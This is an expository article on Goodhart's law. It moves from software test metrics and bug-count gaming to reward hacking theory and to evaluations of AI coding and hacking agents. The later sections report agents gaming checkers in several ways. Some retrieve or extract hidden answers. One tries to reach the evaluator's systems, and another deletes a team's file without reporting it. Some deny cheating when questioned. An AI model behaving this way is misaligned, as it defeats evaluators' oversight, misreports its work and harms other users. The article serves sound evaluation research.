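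Planted faults are themselves a proxy for the mistakes programmers make. In 2014 René Just and colleagues examined 357 real faults from five open-source programs and found that, after controlling for coverage, test suites that detected more planted faults were also more likely to detect the real ones. In 2018 Mike Papadakis and colleagues found that this correlation, too, became weak among suites of equal size. But the suites with the highest mutation scores still detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size.

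Papadakis and colleagues concluded that planted faults are good guidance for improving tests, even though the score predicts poorly. A measure can apparently predict poorly and still be useful for improvement. However, the optimisation pressure was mild, because the researchers selected from existing suites and nobody wrote tests to raise the score.

### Bug counts

Some companies have paid testers bonuses based on how many bugs they report, on the theory that better testers find more. Kaner and Bond describe the likely side effects. A tester who wants a high count will run quick, shallow tests and avoid the slow ones that expose serious faults. Time spent coaching a colleague or researching a bug thoroughly lowers the tester's count. Managers can make a favourite look brilliant by assigning them a part of the program full of bugs, and programmers who know about the bonus may dismiss real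 reports as padding.

Companies also use bug counts to judge whether a program is ready for release. Testers typically find a few bugs at the start, then many, then fewer as the program becomes more stable. Kaner and Bond discuss the work of Erik Simmons, who fitted a standard curve to the weekly counts at Intel and reported good results in using it to predict how long testing would take. They object that the model behind the curve assumes, among other things, that programmers fix every bug instantly and never introduce a new one. But a curve can forecast well for as long as people keep working in the way that produced it, so their claim that an invalid model predicts nothing is too strong.

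A worse problem is that staff can make the forecast come true. Kaner and Bond describe testers who raised the bug count early by testing features they already knew were broken, because an early peak implies an early finish. Later, when the curve was supposed to fall, testers reran old tests that the program had already passed many times. Project managers closed loosely related bugs as duplicates or sent the testers to the movies. At one company, staff wrote bugs on Post-it notes and kept them inside a cubicle until the official count was low enough to add them, though some notes fell off the wall and were lost. A manager who compared the forecast with the recorded counts would have found a close match.

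Kaner had seen most of these practices at consulting clients' sites, and another consultant, Douglas Hoffman, had reported some of them. These accounts are good evidence that people game bug counts and of how they do it, but they can't show how common gaming is or how much harm it does.

Kaner and Bond also cite an experiment on programmers' goals that Gerald Weinberg and Edward Schulman published in 1974. Five teams wrote the same program, each with a different goal, such as using the least memory or making the code as readable as possible. Four teams came first on their own goal and the fifth came second, but none did well on everything. The teams achieved what the experimenters asked for without cheating, but gave up other qualities to do it. This can happen even when a measure is hard to fake.

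### Austin's model of partly measured work

Robert Austin's 1996 book *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, the source of the terms distortion and dysfunction, explains how such trade-offs can leave an employer worse off. In his model, a worker divides effort among tasks that all matter to the customer, but the manager can measure only some of them. The worker cares somewhat about the customer and so does some of each task without any reward.

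Suppose a tester's job is to look for bugs, which the manager can count, and to help colleagues, which the manager can't measure. Each task is worth little without the other, so let the value of a week's work be the hours spent on each, multiplied together. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Bonus for bugs found | Hours hunting bugs | Hours supporting colleagues | Value of the week |
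|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Small | 18 | 18 | 324 |
| Medium | 26 | 12 | 312 |
| Large | 35 | 5 | 175 |

With no bonus, the tester works at an easy pace and neglects bug hunting somewhat. With a small bonus, the tester works six more hours and takes two from colleagues, so bug hunting gains eight hours, and the customer still benefits. As the bonus grows, the tester has little spare effort left, so most of the added hunting comes out of the time for colleagues. With the medium bonus, the week is still worth more than it was without measurement, but the effort is distorted, because the same 38 hours split evenly would have been worth 361. With the large bonus, the scheme is dysfunctional, because the week's value falls below the original 200 even though the tester spends three and a half times as long hunting bugs as with no bonus and the bug count has presumably gone up.

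The manager sees only the bug count, which rises at every step. The early improvement is real and may persuade the manager to increase the bonus. The count doesn't show when the value starts to fall. If the manager could measure and reward both tasks, a 40-hour week split evenly between them would be worth 400.

Kaner and Bond note that several advocates of measurement oppose measuring individuals unless the results stay private and help the person concerned. They suggest that managers read a sample of each tester's bug reports, try to reproduce the bugs, and rate the tester separately on each kind of work. This would cover more of the job than counting does, but it takes far more time, and in 2004 they knew of nobody who had fully put it into practice.

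## Why a measure that predicts well can fail when someone acts on it

Most studies of coupling, coverage and planted faults used programs that nobody had changed to improve their scores. A researcher can use such records to estimate E[T | M = *m*], the average value of the target T among cases whose score M is *m*, which is what a forecaster needs. A team that plans to change the score needs E[T | do(*a*)], the average value of T after someone carries out an action *a*. The "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal notation, marks an intervention, in which someone sets part of a system to a new value instead of observing the value it already has.

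These averages can differ because a score can be high for several reasons. High scores in the records come from the usual causes, while a score that someone deliberately raises goes up because of the action they chose. "Raise the score by two points" does not specify an action. Whether a measure can be used for improvement, or exploited, therefore depends on the action taken. Some actions raise the score but lower the target.

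### A strong predictor and a useless action

Suppose a programmer's score is M = T + G, where T is the quality of their work and G is everything else that affects the score, such as a taste for padded code. T and G are independent and average zero, with variances of 1 and 0.25. The variance of M is then 1.25, and its correlation with T is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, which is very high for a software measure. Among programmers with score *m*, the average quality is *m*/1.25 = 0.8*m*. If one programmer scores 2 points higher than another, the best forecast is that the higher scorer's work is 1.6 points better.

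A manager can use this forecast to hire people, as long as the applicants don't know about the score. But if a programmer who knows about it pads the code enough to raise G by 2, the score rises by 2 and T stays the same. If the programmer instead takes a course that raises T by 2, the score also rises by 2, but the work improves by more than forecast.

Rechecking the correlation may not reveal that people have inflated their scores. If everyone inflates their score by the same amount, the correlation stays the same, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's credit-scoring example.

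Padding also takes time away from real work. Suppose a programmer has a fixed 40-hour week, in which each hour of real work adds 0.2 to T and each hour of padding adds 0.4 to G. Moving ten hours from work to padding lowers T by 2 and raises G by 4, so the score rises by 2. The manager would forecast a gain of 1.6 in the quality of the work, but quality has fallen by 2. The programmer has a reason to do this whenever an hour of padding adds more to the score than an hour of work.

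### A weak predictor and a useful action

Now suppose T = M + U, where M and U are independent with variances of 0.01 and 1. For example, T could be the accuracy of an AI model, M the share of its training examples labeled correctly (in suitable units), and U everything else that affects accuracy. A company has trained many models on data of almost the same quality, so M hardly varies. The correlation between M and T is 0.1/√1.01, or about 0.10, so M accounts for only about 1% of the variation in accuracy, even though raising M by 1 raises T by 1.

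A measure that predicts weakly can therefore still be useful to act on. A researcher who screened measures by correlation would discard this one because the company had kept it nearly constant. The example assumes that the equation holds well outside the range of the records, since a rise of 1 is ten times the standard deviation of M. A careful team would correct a small batch of labels and measure the effect before paying for the rest. A weak correlation is not evidence in favour of a measure either, since many weak predictors have no effect on the target.

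### Four combinations

Whether a measure predicts well or poorly, acting on it may or may not help. Each row of the table below pairs a measure with an action, so the same measure can appear in two rows.

Average traffic speed is an example. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The goal was to shorten everyone's journey, and under normal human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained only to raise the average speed learned to block the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic flowing freely while the cars behind them never got onto the highway.

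The last AI case in the table uses the leaderboard for question-answering systems that Schuff and colleagues studied. Human annotators marked the sentences that support each answer, and one of the leaderboard's scores is the share of those sentences that a system returns. For comparison, the researchers built an artificial system that returned every sentence from all ten articles it was given, which guarantees a perfect result on that score.

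| Prediction | Effect of the action | Software case | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Target improves | Line count for maintenance cost: replace pasted copies with one routine | Average speed for journey times: train cars while keeping them close to human driving |
| Good | Target does not improve | Line count for effort: pad the code | Average speed for journey times: block the on-ramp |
| Poor | Target improves | Mutation score among test suites of equal size: pick the highest-scoring suites | Share of correct labels among models with similar data: correct the wrong labels |
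| Poor | Target does not improve | Lack of cohesion for faults, allowing for size: add a dummy value that every function reads | Share of supporting sentences returned: return every sentence |

### Incentives and causes

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formally defines the difference between gaming and improvement. It treats a person's response to a scoring rule as an intervention in a causal model, a set of equations that specifies which variables determine which others. A rule encourages improvement if people's true quality is higher on average after they respond to it, and gaming otherwise.

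Their running example is a company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source software. Applicants find out and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company's rule has improved its applicants. But if skilled engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions don't make anyone more skilled. As with coupling and class size, records alone would not show which explanation is right.

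Miller and colleagues show that knowing whether a rule scores causes or effects of the target is not enough to tell whether it will be gamed. In their model, practice raises skill, skill raises a test score, and the employer sees only the test score. Applicants choose a change in practice, *p*, and a rise in test score, *z*, to maximise *z* minus the cost. For illustration, let the cost be 0.625*p*² + *kpz* + 0.5*z*². If *k* is −0.5, practice makes it easier to raise the test score. Applicants then choose *p* = 0.5 and *z* = 1.25, and skill rises by half a point. If *k* is +0.5, practice makes it harder to raise the score because it interferes with cramming. Applicants still raise their scores by 1.25, but they cut practice by 0.5 and skill falls by half a point. The employer's old records and the rise in scores would be the same in both cases.

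Miller and colleagues then prove that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge. A procedure that could find a rule that encourages improvement whenever one exists could also be used to discover causes. To learn whether contributions raise skill or skill raises contributions, someone could apply the procedure to a case where people can change only their contributions, and look for a rule that improves skill. If contributions raise skill, the procedure returns a rule. If skill raises contributions, it finds none. Repeating this for every pair of directly connected quantities would give the direction of every link, which generally cannot be learned from observation alone.

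The proof assumes that the causal model has no loops and no hidden common causes, and that people respond at least roughly in their own interest. It also assumes that for every cause, some change to it improves its effect on average. The last assumption can fail, for instance when a change helps half the people and harms the other half equally.

A designer can still create good incentives, and Miller and colleagues deny that theirs is a hardness result. The designer can get the causal knowledge by experiment. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, by Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, gives algorithms for the case where outcomes depend linearly on people's features. The decision-maker tries a series of rules and observes how people respond to each. The paper has separate algorithms for predicting outcomes after people have adapted and for improving those outcomes, since the best rule for one purpose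 may not be the best for the other.

A more recent result, from *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, concerns prediction alone. If the noise is bounded in a certain way, a rule based on causes gives the lowest possible error after any sufficiently large adaptation. A weaker point in this literature is its usual model of people as perfectly informed and rational. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt point out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that such people would cause sudden jumps in a population's behaviour that researchers often don't observe.

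### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can break its relationship with the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises from noise. Anyone who selects for a high M = T + G selects partly for a high G, so the chosen cases are worse than their scores suggest. In the first worked example, people who score 2 have an average quality of 1.6. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, which responds to an earlier version of the list, objects that the effect may be just ordinary error and not what the law is about. The objection is partly right, because choosing the highest scorers still helps and a forecaster can allow for the noise in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest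 form to beat for much the same reason.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves cases outside the range where the relationship between the measure and the target held. Suppose the target T equals M − 0.01M², where M is the measure, and every recorded score is below 10. A straight line fits those records well, since T is 9 when M is 10. But T peaks at 25 when M is 50 and falls back to zero when M is 100. The relationship can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

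In *causal* Goodhart, the person using the measure intervenes in a way that changes the relationship between the measure and what it predicts. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure and nothing else. A teacher who trains pupils in exam technique may raise their scores on two different tests but make one score a poorer guide to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a model trained to predict quality may learn to reward length. Training a chatbot on that reward then produces longer answers that are no better.

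*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone else with goals of their own. Suppose a recruitment agency earns higher fees on some candidates and knows that the employer hires by test score. It can fill its shortlist with high-fee candidates whose test scores overstate how well they work. The employer then hires the top scorer, and the agency collects the higher fee. Incentives can also create the problem, as in the story that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as historically doubtful.

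Historical records are good evidence only about regressional Goodhart, because they already contain the noise that causes it. The other three kinds of Goodhart effect depend on scores, actions or people that the records may not include.

### Proxies that no search can exploit

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where researchers can analyse it mathematically. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, and training searches for policies that earn a high reward. Theorems about the problem compare the proxy reward, which the developers can compute, with the true reward, which measures what they want.

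In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if one policy has a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward cannot lower the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching to a plan with a higher proxy score never makes the owner worse off, although the robot may still leave the kitchen dirty.

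The proxy is safe only if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it. Suppose it can clean each room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, earns a proxy reward of 0.6 and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns a proxy reward of only 0.5, but is worth 1.5 to the owner. The proxy is now hackable, because the robot can increase its proxy reward by switching to a policy that is worth less to the owner.

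Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the available policies include a region in which the system can adjust its probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Otherwise, some small adjustment raises one reward and lowers the other. Limiting the system to nearly optimal policies does not help, because they also include such a region.

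For a finite set of policies, they proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line when each is represented by how often it takes each action in each situation. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that isn't constant must either rank them as the true reward does or reverse them. The paper also extends the theory to systems that plan with a learned model of their environment. With a large set of policies, almost any error in that model can make a worse policy look better, and the guarantee for finite sets does not hold for these systems.

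Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the only offending policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a much narrower test. It compares only the policy that training produces and a trusted reference policy, and the proxy passes if it doesn't rank them in the wrong order.

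### Staying close to known behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of a proxy on how people choose one. A designer has some normal behaviour in mind, such as human driving, and picks a reward that works well for it. They call this behaviour the base policy and define a proxy as a reward with a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. A policy that could have done better is not hacking if it does at least as well as the base policy.

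They also prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. Let *g* be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations, and let *d* be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(*g* − √((1 − *r*²)*d*)) / *r*.

For a fixed correlation of *r* = 0.9 and proxy gain of *g* = 1, the lower bound on the change in true reward depends on how far the policy diverges from the base policy. A policy spread evenly over a third of the base policy's behaviour has a divergence of 2, and its true reward must rise by at least 0.43. If it is spread evenly over only a tenth, the divergence is 9 and the lower bound is −0.34, so the true reward may have fallen.

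*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy and trains for the worst of them. Its limit is *rg* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*d* − *g*²), which gives slightly better figures of 0.46 and −0.33 in these two cases. Both results require that the new policy do only things the base policy sometimes does. For anything else the new policy does, the correlation places no constraint on the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad.

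Laidlaw and colleagues trained systems with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the true reward is negative, so scores nearer zero are better. Human-like driving scored −2,280. Training on average speed alone scored −57,380, but training on average speed with the penalty added scored −1,150. Training directly on the true reward scored −930.

The penalty worked better when it covered the situations a system reached as well as its choice of actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy favoured saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time differed little from the base policy in each action, but the reductions added up and pushed patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. With a penalty on actions alone, the resulting policy did no better than the base policy. These results are for the penalty strength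 that gave the highest true reward of those the researchers tried. A developer who has only the proxy could not choose the strength this way.

### Rare, extreme errors

Developers who train chatbots on a reward model usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that whether this penalty protects the true reward depends on how common very large errors are in the proxy. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

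With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get a huge proxy reward while hardly changing its behaviour. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. If training makes them occur once in a hundred, the average proxy reward rises by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the original model. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs would also raise the average by more than 10, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a rise of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50. Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case catastrophic because the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward gets no better than it was before training. They prove that such policies exist but do not prove that training will find them.

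If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. This can fail if the errors are light-tailed but not independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of average, where it has normal errors with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of true reward. Yet the very highest proxy scores mostly go to outputs with near-average true reward and large errors, so selecting more strongly for high scores eventually brings no gain in true reward.

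When they tested two open reward models, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are also light-tailed. They suspect that dependence between error and quality explains why other researchers have seen true performance fall during training.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reached a related result about tails in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, which distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption of independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting for higher scores keeps raising the goal, even as the correlation between score and goal disappears. By their formulas, people who score above 10 in the first worked example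 would have an average quality of about 8, but the correlation between their scores and their quality would be only about 0.22. A falling correlation among top scorers therefore does not prove that optimisation has stopped working.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a case in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where the goal is smallest. In that case, selecting for high scores drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the errors' tail is lighter.

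### Where the true reward starts to fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on a proxy often raises the true reward before lowering it. For example, suppose a system divides up to 10 hours between two tasks, *x* and *y*. The true reward is 2*x* + *y* and the proxy is *x* + 2*y*. Starting from zero, training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which is two hours of *y* for each hour of *x*. Both rewards rise until the hours run out at *x* = 3.3 and *y* = 6.7, where the true reward is 13.3. After that, the system can raise the proxy only by moving time from *x* to *y*. Moving all of it raises the proxy from 16.7 to 20 and lowers the true reward to 10.

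In general, the limits on what a system can do act like flat walls, and training slides along each wall it meets. The true reward is more likely to fall when the true and proxy rewards, treated as directions, are separated by a wide angle, and after training has already met several walls. Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 simulated cases. The environments were small and the rewards random, so this figure shows that the pattern is common in such settings but does not estimate how often it occurs in real systems.

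They also give a rule for stopping training in time. The developer sets an upper limit, *θ*, on the angle between the true reward and the proxy. Training stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin *θ* times the rate when movement is unobstructed. In the example, the angle is about 37° and the unobstructed rate is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. Along the wall the rate is only 0.71, so training stops at the corner, before the true reward falls.

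The rule prevented the fall in every simulation, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It gives up reward because it has to allow for every true reward within the angle, including those that would have kept rising. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping at the wall would have yielded 16.7 instead of 20. The guarantee also no longer holds if the developer sets the limit on the angle too low. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy.

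## AI agents scored by test suites and automatic checkers

An AI agent is a model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. Many agents write software, and developers usually score them by running tests on the code the agents write. Programmers originally wrote such tests to judge a program, but here people use the results to predict how much useful work the agent that wrote the program can do.

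### How the scoring works

Suppose a date library returns the wrong weekday for 29 February. An evaluator gives the agent a description of the fault and a copy of the library in an isolated environment, where the agent can read and edit files and run programs. When the agent stops, a separate program called the checker runs a set of tests. One test gets the weekday of 29 February 2024 from the library and checks that it is Thursday. The agent passes the task only if every test passes. An agent that passes 300 out of 500 tasks has a pass rate of 60%.

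SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely quoted benchmarks of this kind, has 500 tasks taken from real bugs and feature requests in 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the agent sees the code before the original fix and the description of the issue. The checker then runs tests that failed before that fix and should now pass, along with tests that already passed and should still pass. The second group catches fixes that break something else.

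An agent could pass the weekday test by correcting the calculation or by adding a line that returns Thursday for the tested date. The pass rate would be the same either way. A second test on 29 February 2020, which was a Saturday, would expose the shortcut, but only if the agent did not know about that test in advance.

### What a passing patch predicts

Even when an agent passes the tests without cheating, the result may not predict well whether anyone would want the code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this by asking the projects' maintainers. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that maintainers can merge into the project or send back.

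Four maintainers from three of the twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

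After this adjustment, the models' pass rates were still 24 percentage points higher on average than their merge rates, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem.

A test suite of this kind is much better at ruling patches out than at showing that they are ready to use. When maintainers reviewed failed patches from 27 tasks, they found only one task where the checker had rejected a valid repair.

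The gap can arise without any gaming, because the tests check what the code does and don't reward an agent for making it easy to read and maintain, which maintainers also care about. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after comments, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. However, some conditions favoured the agents, since METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

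A forecaster could estimate merge rates by halving every pass rate, much as Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician subtracts a known amount from every credit score, but only while the ratio between the two rates stays the same. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were improving about 10 points a year more slowly than pass rates. The difference shrank to 4 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that had been the best available at release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the correction for current agents is unknown.

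### Why the use of SWE-bench Verified changed

In February 2026 OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures progress among the strongest coding models. According to Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, OpenAI's two reasons were contamination and the design of the tests. Contamination means that a model's training data included the tasks or their answers, which is likely when both come from public projects. The model may then reproduce a fix that it could not have worked out itself.

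OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict. A developer wrote them to confirm one particular change, so a different but equally good repair may fail. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, which it considered relatively low.

How much flawed tasks matter depends on the scores being compared. Suppose 8% of the tasks reject any repair except the original one. An agent that scores 60% is still clearly ahead of one that scores 40%. But a perfect engineer who had never seen the original repairs would score 92%, so an agent that scores 95% must have passed some of the flawed tasks, perhaps from memory. As models approach the top of the scale, flaws and leaked answers account for more of the remaining difference between them. The news site The Decoder, in its report on METR's study, wrote that the benchmark "is (or was)" one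 of the most important in its field.

Agents can also look up an answer during the test. The faults in SWE-bench Verified are real ones that the projects have since repaired, so an agent that can reach a later version of the code can copy the repair, as the US standards agency NIST explains. Moving to a newer benchmark does not remove this problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review of recent cases by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark. A second model, acting as auditor, judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. Neither the pass rate nor the audit gives Claude's true ability, because the pass rate includes retrieved solutions and Claude might have solved some of those tasks unaided.

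### Attempted cheating in cybersecurity tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looked for rule-breaking in its own tests of hacking ability. In these tests, an agent has to find a hidden string of characters (a flag) inside a simulated computer system. Each task limits what the agent may do, and the checker only has to compare the submitted string with the correct one.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. A language model read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning where AISI had it, and marked the attempts that contained cheating. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had found. AISI treats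 the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

All five models tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%, GPT-5.5 at 11.4%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview at 7.8%. With 475 runs, chance alone could move a rate of 14% by about three points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models is unreliable. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes the differences largely to how developers trained each model.

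These rates count attempts to cheat, not how far cheating inflated the scores. AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing any capability result, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheat remains in those results. This is reassuring, but manual review depends on people finding every cheat and takes time that an automatic checker was supposed to save.

Neither questioning the models nor reading their written reasoning detected cheating reliably. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some called a forbidden action permitted, though they may have misunderstood the rules. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cases. In other cases, a model's reasoning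 discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model took it.

### One model, three estimates

METR, which summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, had more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve relating this time to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

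In its June evaluation, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
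|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the agent's actions are the same in all three rows. This is partly because METR has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, so a few results on those tasks can move the curve a long way. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate's interval extends past five working years.

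The appropriate row depends on what the reader wants to know. If the question is whether the model will do a job properly when asked, cheating counts as failure and the relevant figure is 11.3 hours. That figure may be too low as an estimate of the most the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. The top figure includes credit for solutions the model never produced, and METR considers its tasks unreliable at that length.

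METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which may have had weaknesses too. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

### Tests that count the cheats

Some researchers have built tasks to measure how often agents cheat. ImpossibleBench uses tests that an agent can pass only by violating the specification. For example, the instructions might ask for the correct weekday for 29 February 2024, which was a Thursday, while the test demands Friday. An agent that follows the instructions fails, so every pass counts as a violation. Scoring is easy because nobody has to interpret the agent's reasoning or motives.

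An agent may also cheat on an impossible task when it wouldn't cheat on one it could solve honestly. AISI found an example by accident when it set up a task incorrectly, leaving it with no solution. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. It did no damage, but AISI believes the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

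*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to ordinary coding tasks that can still be solved honestly. The loopholes are designed so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Efroni also uses the benchmark to test whether a warning in the instructions prevents cheating, including by methods the warning doesn't mention. The planted loopholes are also a proxy for real ones, much as planted faults are for programmers' real mistakes. A model might avoid the planted loopholes and use others that nobody thought to monitor.

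Hidden tests improved the detection of cheating only slightly in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), though they seem a simpler way to catch a program written to satisfy the visible tests. *EvilGenie* compared them with a language model acting as judge and a check for changes to the test files, using human review as the standard. The judge was very effective when the cheating was unambiguous. Hidden tests may have added little because, as in the weekday example, a hidden test catches a shortcut only if it covers a case the shortcut gets wrong.

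A benchmark can also build such checks into its main score. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) describes PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can train other AI models with limited computing power. Some agents trained on the test data or downloaded a model someone else had already finished, so the benchmark checks for cheating before reporting performance.

### Falling rates and the Gray Swan tracker

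On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking that includes how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, that Gray Swan ran each variant five times, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst rate, at 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. With margins of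 error this wide, the results can distinguish the best models from the worst but can't rank the best models against each other.

On these tasks, newer models were in many cases caught cheating less often than older ones from the same developer. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times the rate of Opus 5.5. Gray Swan gave the models the same scenarios, so a change in the test cannot explain the difference. Different tests could account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and the 12.6% that AISI recorded for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

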